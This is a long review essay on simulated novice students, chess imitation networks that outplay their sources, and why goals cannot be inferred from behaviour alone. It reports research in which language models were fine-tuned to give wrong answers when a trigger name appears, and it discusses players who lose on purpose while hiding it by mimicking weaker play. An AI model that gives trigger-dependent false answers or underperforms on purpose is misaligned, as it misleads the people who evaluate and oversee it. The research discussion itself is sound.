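People also ask general-purpose language models to act as if they knew less than they do, most often as simulated students for teachers to practise on. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of doing this a "competence paradox". They argue that a language model can't set aside methods it has already learned, so its mistakes may be surface changes to an expert's reasoning rather than the result of a real misconception.

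The models' behaviour supports this. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested 11 models on 489 questions from a national test of American schoolchildren. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student across all grades and both subjects. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that questions people find hard were often trivial for the models, even when the prompt told them to act as weak students.

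Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared GPT-4.1 with recordings of ten students who talked while solving chemistry problems. One student said only "Two atoms", but the model, asked to continue as a novice, laid out a solution to the whole problem. It also predicted that the students would get 69 per cent of the steps right, but they got about 36 per cent. Given more information about the problem and the student's earlier attempts, it predicted 83 per cent.

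A real misconception should also respond to the right correction. A child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column needs to hear about borrowing, and advice about a different mistake shouldn't help. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, turned this into a test. They told seven models to act as a student who had given a certain wrong answer, and then gave feedback that addressed the actual misconception, addressed a different one, or merely pointed out that the answer was wrong. Their score is

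F_T − ½ (F_M + F_G)

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates at which the model changes to the correct answer after targeted, misdirected and generic feedback. A faithful student would score close to 1. On arithmetic problems, the largest model corrected itself 96, 94 and 93 per cent of the time, for a score of about 0.02. The models seem to have treated any criticism as a cue to solve the problem properly.

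The test is a little unfair, because Do and colleagues did not tell the models which misconception led to the wrong answer. But when the models were asked to explain the answer first, the stronger ones often gave an explanation that fitted the misconception, then dropped it after any feedback. Fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour raised one small model's score by 0.56.

It is still unclear whether stronger models make worse novices. In Do and colleagues' study, models that were better at solving the problems were less selective about feedback. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, report nearly the opposite. They studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, each with at least one departure from the pupil's assigned knowledge. In most departures, the pupil showed too much knowledge. When Xu and colleagues recreated some of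 these situations with five versions of GPT, the more capable ones generally stayed in character better, although more reasoning effort did not reliably help.

The instructions may explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues gave their models a detailed profile of what the pupil knew and misunderstood, and a more capable model may follow such a profile more closely. The comparison is also biased against GPT-5.3-chat, because every recreated situation was one where it had already failed. It repeated its failures more often when it was shown the earlier conversation. In the subtraction lessons, it did so 62 per cent of the time when given only the teacher's question and between 70 and 90 per cent when the earlier conversation was included.

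Maia-2 has an advantage over these simulated students because it learned from millions of real mistakes, while a prompted language model has to make them up. It can therefore reproduce weak players' moves fairly well while keeping the knowledge that would have prevented their mistakes. That is good enough for a sparring partner, but it's a drawback if the simulation is meant to reveal what a learner knows, so *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at changing the model's knowledge instead of relying on prompts.

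The closest language-model parallel to the Maia-2 probes is an experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of error when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using only Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes still mostly tracked the truth even though the model's output did not. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in accuracy between Alice's answers and Bob's.

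Mallen and colleagues describe Bob's answers as untruthful, but the fine-tuning examples would be the same whether Bob was lying or bad at arithmetic. In either case, the model could represent the correct answer while giving the wrong one.

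## Why can a model trained on weaker players outplay them?

The weakest Maia network learned chess from players rated between 1100 and 1199, yet it plays better than they do. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say that facing it is "more like playing a committee of 1100-rated players" than facing one of them. Maia plays the move it gives the highest probability, so it rarely makes a mistake that only a few of these players would make.

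According to Anderson and colleagues, every Maia network plays above its training level for this reason. The ratings on the bots' public profiles only partly support this. On Lichess, the 1100 network has a blitz rating of 1446, but the 1900 network has only 1686, more than 200 points below the players it imitates. A good explanation of the committee effect should therefore also account for why it disappears among stronger players.

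### Sampling and voting

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put the committee effect into mathematical form. (A different Zhang led the work on Allie.) They score a policy f by its average reward R(f), which in chess could be the average chance of winning after its moves. A model "transcends" its k sources, f₁ to f_k, if it does better than the best of them:

R(model) > max R(fᵢ)

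Their proofs assume that all the sources face the same positions equally often and that the model has unlimited data. A perfect imitator then learns the average of the sources' policies:

f̄(a | s) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(a | s)

Sampling a move from this average is like picking a source at random and playing its move. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator's reward is therefore the average of the sources' rewards, which can't be higher than the best source's reward.

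Lowering the temperature changes this because the model always takes its top choice as the temperature approaches zero, and that choice is the move that would win a vote among the sources. *Transcendence* proves that if always taking the top choice scores higher than the best source, then sampling at any low enough temperature does too. This happens with a single player who usually finds the best move but sometimes moves at random. It also happens with a group of specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in one part of the game and randomly elsewhere. In both cases the errors are spread evenly over many moves, so the best move still gets the most votes.

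This is why KataGo's human network won most of its games when it always played its top move and lost most of them when it sampled. It probably also explains why a lower temperature helped the StarCraft agent. Allie's results fit this explanation too. When Zhang and colleagues had Allie sample its moves at temperature 1 against players rated about 1100, it performed at 1134, while the Maia network closest to the players' rating performed at 1251.

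### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose that in one position the best move has a 40 per cent probability and five errors have 12 per cent each. A model that always picks the most probable move will be right every time, while a typical player is right only 40 per cent of the time. In a second position, a tempting blunder has 45 per cent, the best move 40 per cent and three other errors 5 per cent each, so the same model will always play the blunder.

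Intermediate temperatures show how this develops. Applying a temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

| Temperature | Scattered errors: best move | Shared error: best move | Shared error: tempting blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 38% | 62% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

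In the second position, lowering the temperature slightly makes the best move a little more likely, because it removes the three rare errors. Lowering it further makes the blunder dominate. Averaging therefore recovers the move that serves a shared aim only when players' errors are spread across different moves, and it strengthens errors that most players share.

A player's habitual error still counts as scattered if other players in the group have different habits. An appendix to *Transcendence* describes two players who choose the correct action, in the middle, less than half the time. One has a favourite mistake on the left and the other has one on the right. If each is right 40 per cent of the time and makes the favourite mistake the other 60 per cent, their average gives the middle action 40 per cent and each mistake 30 per cent. The correct action wins the vote even though each player's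 most frequent choice is wrong.

Weak chess players do share some mistakes. Anderson and colleagues give the example of b6, a tempting but wrong pawn move that the Maia networks predict up to a rating of around 1500. A committee of players rated 1100 would play it every time. Maia's prediction is also the move it would play, so it would have made the severe blunders that it predicts exactly. Jiao and colleagues collected further examples from Maia-2 at its lowest rating.

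Adding members to a committee doesn't correct the errors that most of them share. Suppose players choose between two moves, and 60 per cent of them choose correctly in most positions, but only 40 per cent do in the hardest fifth. The average player is right 56 per cent of the time. A huge committee deciding by majority vote is right 80 per cent of the time and wrong in all the hard positions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the general result that a large committee's error rate stays above zero when its members tend to fail on the same cases.

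Committees of language models have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Shared errors may not fully explain why the vote did worse than the best model, because it also gave the weaker models equal weight.

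Shared errors make it even harder to infer a goal from such a model. At a low temperature, the model makes the tempting blunder every time, because voting has removed the variation that might have suggested the players were unsure. Under the Boltzmann model, such consistency suggests a very reliable player who wants the position after the blunder.

Lowering the temperature can remove minority aims as well as mistakes. If 60 Minecraft players at the mouth of a cave go in to look for diamonds and 40 turn back to chop wood, a model trained on them that always takes its top choice will go in every time, just as it would if the 40 had turned back by mistake.

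### Training on players below a rating limit

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their theory by training models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games written out as text, much as Karvonen had. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. To measure the models' strength, they had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, whose ratings came from games against Maia bots.

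At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay those players. The first two models outplayed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Ratings based on games between bots are less precise than those of human players, but this could hardly explain a gain of about 500 points.

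Most of the gain came from avoiding blunders in a small number of critical positions. In 100 games played by the weakest of the three models, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, according to Stockfish, and by more than 5 points in some positions. In one of these, the player could take a rook or a bishop with the queen but would then lose the queen. As the temperature fell, the model settled on a safe move that won a pawn and gave check. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose only from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent.

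### Is it a lack of diversity or a lack of calculation?

*Transcendence* attributes the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training data. A player rated 1000 might be roughly a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but the same relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. To check this, the team measured the entropy of the moves people chose in about 3,000 common positions for each training set. Entropy is higher when choices are more spread out. It was highest for players up to 1000 and lowest for players up to 1500.

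This agrees with the explanation but doesn't test it very directly. Entropy measures how varied the moves are, regardless of which is best. In the first example above, swapping the best move with one of the five errors would leave the entropy the same, but the top choice would always be wrong. The common positions also come mostly from openings and endgames, where several moves may be equally good. With only three training sets, many other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

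Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, agree that the weakest Maia networks gain from averaging out individual mistakes, but give a different reason why imitators fall behind strong players. Stronger players calculate more, and a network that picks a move without looking ahead can't reproduce this. The 1900 network fell clearly short of its players except in bullet games, where people have very little time to calculate.

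Jacob, Wu and colleagues then added a 50-step look-ahead search that used the network's own estimates of who would win but stayed close to the moves people usually play. With the best setting for each network, search raised accuracy in predicting human moves from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent for players rated 1100 and from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for players rated 1900. Some settings won more than 90 per cent of games against the 1900 network without search and still predicted human moves more accurately than that network. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that search made Maia's predictions worse, and Jacob, Wu and colleagues got the same result when they let the search depart too far from human habits.

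The tests of Allie help to separate the two effects. Always taking the top choice instead of sampling raised Allie's performance from 2136 to 2260 against players rated 2500, with its rating input set to about the same level. This gain of about 120 points from voting still left Allie 240 points short, a gap that search closed. At this level, at least, the lack of calculation matters more than the scatter in the players' errors.

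At every level, an imitator probably gains strength relative to its sources because voting removes their slips, and loses strength because it doesn't calculate. The gain is larger when the sources are rated 1100, since they make many slips and calculate little, but the loss is larger when they are rated 1900.

This would also explain why the Maia networks differ so little in strength. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that any two of the five networks they compared chose the same move in 65 to 79 per cent of positions. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess user jk_182 had three of the networks solve 20,552 tactical puzzles without search. When a puzzle counted as solved if the first move was right, the 1100, 1500 and 1900 networks had performance ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435. Puzzle ratings are not on the same scale as ratings from games. Players rated 1900 seem to differ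 from players rated 1100 largely in making fewer slips and calculating better, and most of both differences disappear when a network plays its top choice without search.

### Other ways to exceed the sources

Voting works only if people make different errors, but Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions. They call the removal of differing errors "skill denoising" and describe two more ways a model can outperform its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization".

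They tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts such as who governs a city. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts, held false beliefs about others and wrote paragraphs about what they believed. A language model then learned from these paragraphs.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always took its top choice. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The gain from taking the top choice came in the most favourable case for voting, because the experts' false beliefs were drawn independently.

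Skill selection drops the assumption that all sources face the same inputs. It needs people to speak or act more often in the areas they know well. Suppose that one player understands only openings and another only endgames, so that each is right about half of all positions. If the first wrote 90 per cent of the comments on openings and the second 90 per cent of those on endgames, a model that imitated the comments would be right 90 per cent of the time, even at temperature 1. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both requires

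E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is how well expert a does on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that an answer to x in the training data came from a. The formula requires that the better expert on a question also tends to be the one who answers it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a is better on every question and writes most of the answers, the formula holds, but b's occasional answers still make the mixture worse than a alone.

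In the experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. With enough experts, the model's accuracy came close to 100 per cent, and it was higher when the experts kept more strictly to their own areas. The false beliefs again seem to have been random for each expert, so voting may have contributed to the accuracy. Something similar could happen in chess when players who know an opening well reach it more often than others do. But a player who often reaches difficult endgames isn't necessarily good at them.

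Skill generalization concerns questions that none of the experts in the training data could answer. One expert might know who wrote a film and another what award that writer won. The model has to combine the two facts to say what award the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will learn to combine facts if this is simpler than memorising the combined answers it sees in training. Memorising requires storing one entry per combined answer, while combining requires storing one entry per basic fact plus a procedure of fixed size.

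The largest training set contained 80,000 combined answers, each within one expert's knowledge, compared with 54,500 basic facts. Learning to combine facts should therefore have been simpler than memorising the answers, unless the procedure for combining them took more space than about 25,000 entries. The model correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that needed facts from more than one expert, while a simple guessing rule answered 20 per cent, so it learned to combine facts only to a limited extent. When it could write down the intermediate step, such as the writer's name, its accuracy rose to over 60 per cent, because each step was then a question that at least one expert could answer.

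### Do any of these need the goal?

None of the three methods requires the model to represent what its sources were trying to do. Voting requires only the frequency of each action, selection requires signs of who is likely to be acting, and generalization requires the model to capture how facts fit together. The reward function is part of the definition of transcendence, but the researchers use it only to score the finished model. If they scored the same chess model by the rules of antichess, its moves would stay the same, and lowering the temperature would probably worsen its score.

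A model might still represent something close to the goal. *Transcendence* includes a map of one chess model's internal states, in which positions with similar winning chances tend to lie close together. The researchers see this as a sign that the model learned something about reward without receiving it directly. But each game's text ended with the result, so the model also learned to predict who won. Even if the moves alone had produced this pattern, the model would not need a separate goal to play as well as it does at low temperatures.

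The same paper mentions another way to exceed the demonstrators that does use the goal. Decision Transformer is trained on sequences of actions labelled with the score they earned, and a user can then request a higher score than any in its training data. The labels supply the goal, as they did when the StarCraft researchers told their network to win, though in StarCraft this made no noticeable difference.

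Voting also limits how well a model can play. Once the model always takes its top choice, lowering the temperature further changes nothing. A strong move that almost no weak player would consider will never win the vote, but a program that had recovered the goal of checkmate from the same weak games could find it by searching further ahead. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that removing errors by voting is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their framework.

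## Can goals and errors be told apart from behaviour alone?

An imitator can outplay the people it learned from without representing what they wanted. An analyst who wants to know the players' goal has to infer it from their moves, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that moves alone cannot determine it. This holds even if the analyst knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so observing more behaviour doesn't help.

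### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. They prove this by choosing the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Three extreme pairs of planner and reward function perfectly explain the moves of a chess player rated 1100. In the first, the planner ignores its goal, so the player would make the same moves whatever they wanted. In the second, the planner is perfect and the reward function gives 1 for each move the player makes and 0 for every other move, so even a blunder counts as a success. Armstrong said in a short talk that, on this account, every decision of our lives is the best we could have made. In the third, each of the player's moves earns −1 and every other move earns 0, and a perfectly anti-rational planner always picks the move with the lowest reward.

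A sensible explanation can also be reversed without changing its predictions. If a player's moves fit "wants to win and plans imperfectly", they also fit "wants to lose and plans so badly that they often win". Someone who wanted to help the player would act in opposite ways depending on which explanation they believed.

The three-move player from the start of the report has winning chances of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20 after moves A, B and C, and a β of 10. Every row below gives the same choice probabilities of 62, 37 and 1 per cent.

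| Explanation | Rewards for A, B and C | β | What a perfect planner with this goal would play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.55, 0.20 | 10 | A |
| Rewards halved, β doubled | 0.30, 0.275, 0.10 | 20 | A |
| 1 added to each reward | 1.60, 1.55, 1.20 | 10 | A |
| Signs of rewards and β reversed | −0.60, −0.55, −0.20 | −10 | C |
| Goal ignored | 0, 0, 0 | None (fixed habits) | Any of them |

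Halving the rewards or adding 1 to each makes no difference to a helper, because A remains the best move. Reversing the signs makes the player's worst move the one they most want. Armstrong and Mindermann add a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in a similar setting. Whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the helper fall short by at least half of the largest possible amount.

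### Does the simplest explanation win?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three extreme pairs need only a program for the policy and a few more instructions, so they are among the simplest pairs. Reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the conclusion.

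They also argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the extreme ones because it must specify how far people fall short of their goals in each situation. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A policy includes only what people pay, whereas a sensible pair must also specify how much of each price was a mistake and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

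This part of the argument is a conjecture. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the submitted version did not justify its assumption about complexity. The reviewer found the authors' later explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

The conjecture seems weakest for strong players. A table listing a chess engine's move in every position would be enormous, but a program that searches for checkmate is short. If that program is the shortest way to produce the moves, then "do exactly what the engine did" has to contain it plus an extra instruction, so the sensible explanation is slightly simpler. The case is less clear for a weak player, because describing the errors takes up much of the program and the moves alone don't show that they are errors.

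Even for the engine, preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the reversed pair. "Pick the move with the highest chance of giving checkmate" is about as short as "pick the move with the lowest chance of failing to", and the latter could describe a planner that wants to fail but is very bad at it. If the reversed explanation needed ten more bits, a common rule that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit would make it about a thousand times less likely. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no observation could change those odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. Either explanation is therefore good enough for predicting what someone will do, but a helper still has to choose between them.

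### What stays ambiguous even for a perfect player

A player's goals remain partly ambiguous even if the analyst knows that the player never errs. A reward of zero everywhere makes every move equally good, so it fits any perfect player. The analyst can exclude it by assuming that the player sometimes chooses each of the best moves, because a player with zero reward would then sometimes make every legal move.

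Potential shaping is harder to exclude. It changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ gives each state a number, with 0 for the end of the game, and the discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. In chess, Φ could be a tenth of the player's lead in material, counted in pawns. With γ = 1, winning a rook immediately adds 0.5 to the reward, and losing it again subtracts 0.5. The value of any remaining lead is subtracted on the last move. The extra rewards over a whole game add up to −Φ at the starting position, whatever the player does, so they never affect which moves are best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the current view that the behaviour of a noisy but otherwise rational expert determines the reward only up to such a potential. *Learning Rewards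 in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that the complete rewards also cannot be recovered in games between several agents, even with infinite data, and proposes a weaker target called "strategic identifiability".

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares how ambiguous a data source leaves the reward function with how much ambiguity is acceptable for a given use. If all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result, nobody needs to know which is true. Rewards that differ only by shaping have the same best policies, so a chess program could use any of them.

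A perfect player can reveal less about their goals than an imperfect one. Someone who always plays A shows only that A is best. A Boltzmann player who plays B in 37 per cent of cases and C in 1 per cent also shows that B is nearly as good as A and that C is much worse. The errors give this extra information only if they follow the Boltzmann formula.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong the formula can be before it gives misleading results. An analyst who uses the wrong positive β is still guaranteed to rank all policies correctly, but no other kind of error is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. If the analyst needs only the best policy, it is enough for the player's most frequent action in every situation to be the best one. Even this milder condition fails when most weak chess players fall for the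 same trap.

Skalse and Abate also show that a reward function can fit behaviour perfectly in the setting where it was learned and fail elsewhere. Suppose a chess move allows two replies, and opponents choose each half the time. A reward of 1 after either reply averages 1, and so does a reward of 101 after one and −99 after the other. No behaviour against these opponents can distinguish the two reward functions. Against new opponents who choose the first reply only 40 per cent of the time, the averages are 1 and −19. Because the two rewards can be arbitrarily large and still average 1, even a tiny change in the opponents can make the inferred reward function useless. This is a worst case, and this particular ambiguity disappears if the analyst lets rewards depend only on positions and moves, not on the replies.

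More varied observations can resolve much of the ambiguity about a perfect player's goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an analyst who can choose the environments needs only a few experiments to learn the reward as fully as theory allows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observing a noisily rational agent with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover that reward up to a constant. Neither result helps with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a reversed planner with a reversed goal behaves like the original pair in every environment.

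### What else could identify the goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that telling goals from errors requires assumptions about human psychology. They call these "normative assumptions" because they define what counts as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They simulated agents that moved around a grid with good and bad locations. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers trained a neural network to model how each agent planned, so that they could infer the agent's rewards from its path. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. This still allowed the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that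 the agent was close to optimal or that they already knew its rewards on some tasks.

The results were mixed. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias did. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. So the assumptions remove the theoretical obstacle, but the inference is still hard. Chess has a known reward, so it could provide the training examples that one version of this method needs. The resulting planner would help in other tasks only if people made similar errors there, and Shah and colleagues think people's biases probably differ between tasks.

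Another reply is to use evidence beyond actions, such as what people say. Fischer blamed the television cameras for his lost bishop. If that was true, the capture was a mistake, but a player who had gambled deliberately might have said the same to save face. Speaking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to a person's moves and statements together.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes two scenarios for how much speech could help in practice. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of preferences and biases, and an algorithm can then interpret everything else that people have written about them. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too tangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very close to having a taste. The language model that identified spoken goals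 in recordings of an open-world game is modest evidence for the optimistic scenario, though recognising a stated goal is easier than deciding whether a habit is a taste or an error.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Most players rated 1100 who had just lost a piece to a three-move trap would surely take the move back if shown the refutation. This would distinguish their mistake from a sacrifice that they stand by. The comparison assumes that people's judgement after an explanation is closer to their goal than their original choice was. That is plausible in chess, but less so when an explanation could change what someone wants.

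Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the decision process. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that pair. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he will. Both versions of Alice are rational, but they have opposite goals and different beliefs. A variable called "card estimate" or "player estimate" in the program behind her choice could settle which version is correct only if somebody first established that the variable means what its name suggests. The probes of Maia-2 avoided that problem because a program could check each fact against the board, but no such check exists for a goal.

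Finally, one can reply that some of these pairs are too implausible to take seriously. Nobody has ever met a perfectly anti-rational person, and it is hard to see how one could survive. This seems right, and it is roughly how people understand each other. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to someone in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy them. Predictive success can justify the former, but plausibility has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of evolution or of one's own mind. Plausibility easily rules out extreme cases, such as a player who wants to lose and keeps winning by mistake, but it does much less to settle ordinary ones, such as whether a player who often launches unsound attacks misjudges them or enjoys attacking.

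### Ratings already contain the goal

Ranked games seem to escape all this, since a user can raise Maia-2's rating input and get better moves. But the rating gives the model information about the goal. In the basic Elo system, a player's rating changes after each game by

K · (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the score that the two players' ratings predicted, and K sets the size of the change. Nothing about the moves enters the formula. A rating is a summary of how much reward a player has collected, adjusted for the strength of the opponents.

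Mathieu and colleagues gave their StarCraft network each player's matchmaking rating (MMR). They compare this to labelling recordings with the reward earned and later asking for a high reward, "with the MMR as the reward".

The moves in a chess database show that players differ, but the ratings determine which players count as better. If someone swapped every win and loss in the database and recomputed the ratings, the moves would stay the same and a network could predict them just as well. But the rating scale would be reversed, so a user who asked for the highest rating would get the play of the people who actually lost most.

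A model trained only on moves, without ratings or results, could still learn a good deal. Karvonen's network estimated players' skill without being given ratings, although Karvonen needed ratings to find that estimate and to tell which end of its scale meant strong play. Such a model could also learn that players who can give checkmate on the next move do so far more often than random choice would, and that they usually avoid moves that let their opponent give checkmate. Inferring that players want to give checkmate requires the further assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This weak assumption rules out both the player who ignores the goal and the reversed player.

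The assumption that players intend whatever they choose more often than chance works so well in chess because checkmate is a single, clearly defined event that ends the game. It would not help the model recognise a mistake such as a pawn capture that most players rated 1100 fall for, since they also choose that capture more often than chance. In Minecraft, the same assumption would support a long list of goals, including chopping wood, sleeping in beds and perhaps walking into lava.

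### Players who lose on purpose

Even in chess, some players don't want to give checkmate. A sandbagger loses on purpose to lower their rating, so their goal within each game is the opposite of everyone else's, and they may pursue it with great skill. Nobody can dismiss this goal as implausible, and a model that always explained losses as a lack of skill would get such a player wrong.

Repeated blunders can sometimes identify a sandbagger. Suppose that strong players who are trying to win leave their queen to be taken in 1 game in 100, that sandbaggers do so in half their games, and that 1 strong player in 100 is currently a sandbagger. If a strong player loses the queen this way in one game, the probability that the player is a sandbagger is about 34 per cent. If it happens in three games out of three, the odds are more than 1,200 to 1 that the player is a sandbagger. This calculation depends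 on how often honest players make that blunder, which an analyst can learn only from players whose goal is already clear.

A more careful sandbagger could let a Maia network trained on players rated 1500 choose every move. The moves would then look exactly like the network's usual imitation of a weaker player, so no analysis of them could reveal that the sandbagger wanted to lose. Finding that out would require other evidence, such as the player later entering a tournament for weak players and winning it. That would also show that losing was only a means of winning the tournament.

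If a player loses on purpose, their rating falls just as it would if they had become worse, so a rating cannot distinguish a player who fails to win from one who isn't trying to. Ratings measure skill in chess, Go and StarCraft only because nearly everyone who plays ranked games wants to win.

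## Does it help to have demonstrators of several skill levels?

Ratings can't reveal whether players are trying to win. But if an analyst assumes that all the players in a set of games share a goal, and knows roughly how good each is at reaching it, differences between the moves of stronger and weaker players are evidence about that goal. Suppose players rated 1100 often make a tempting pawn capture. Their games don't show whether they like the resulting position or missed the refutation. If players rated 1900, who are better at getting what both groups want, usually leave the pawn alone, the capture was probably a mistake.

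Both assumptions matter. If the two groups might want different things, the stronger players could be leaving the pawn simply out of preference. If the analyst didn't know which group was stronger, they could just as reasonably conclude that leaving the pawn was the mistake.

### Adding weaker players to a perfect one

The feasible reward set contains all the reward functions that fit what the analyst has seen and assumed. For a perfect player, these are the reward functions under which no other way of playing would earn more. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) studied how this set changes when the analyst also observes weaker players. They assume that one expert is perfect and that each of the others earns at most a known amount ξ less total reward than the perfect one. One of their motivating examples is a racing team with data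 from professionals, test drivers and young talents.

In their simplest example, the perfect expert takes action A₁ in some situation, a weaker expert takes A₂, and the two behave identically afterwards. The first expert's perfection implies that r(A₁) ≥ r(A₂). The weaker expert adds the condition

r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ ξ

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first condition allows half of all possible pairs of rewards. With ξ = 0.2, the two conditions together allow 18 per cent.

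The weaker expert therefore helps by limiting how bad the alternatives can be. In general, the loss from an action that only a weaker expert takes can't exceed ξ divided by how often that expert takes it. Suppose a strong player loses at most 5 percentage points of winning chance per game on average (ξ = 5), and plays a certain risky move in one game out of ten. That move can lower the winning chance by at most 50 points, or by at most 5 if the player chose it in every game. An expert who behaves exactly like the perfect one adds no information, and neither does one whose ξ is so large that any behaviour would satisfy it. The most useful weaker experts do nearly as well as the perfect one while taking different actions.

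Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set takes at least as much data as estimating the original one, and can take much more when the weaker experts choose at random among many actions. Adding weaker experts also doesn't help distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, because shaping doesn't change how far each expert falls short of optimal performance.

Experts can also differ in ways other than skill. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every expert is optimal apart from some deliberate randomness in their choices, but that the experts act in different environments or weigh future rewards differently. One expert's choices determine the reward function except for one unknown number per state, the value the expert expects from that state onward. Two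 experts with the same reward function leave two unknowns per state, but every action in every state gives an equation that links them. With |S| states, the analyst can recover the reward function up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1.

Two experts in the same environment can be enough to recover their intentions if one is more patient than the other. But no number of experts is enough if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does, because we can't tell from their choices how much they like sunshine for its own sake. Rolland and colleagues' results depend on differences in circumstances, so they don't apply to a chess database whose players differ mainly in skill.

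### When nobody is perfect

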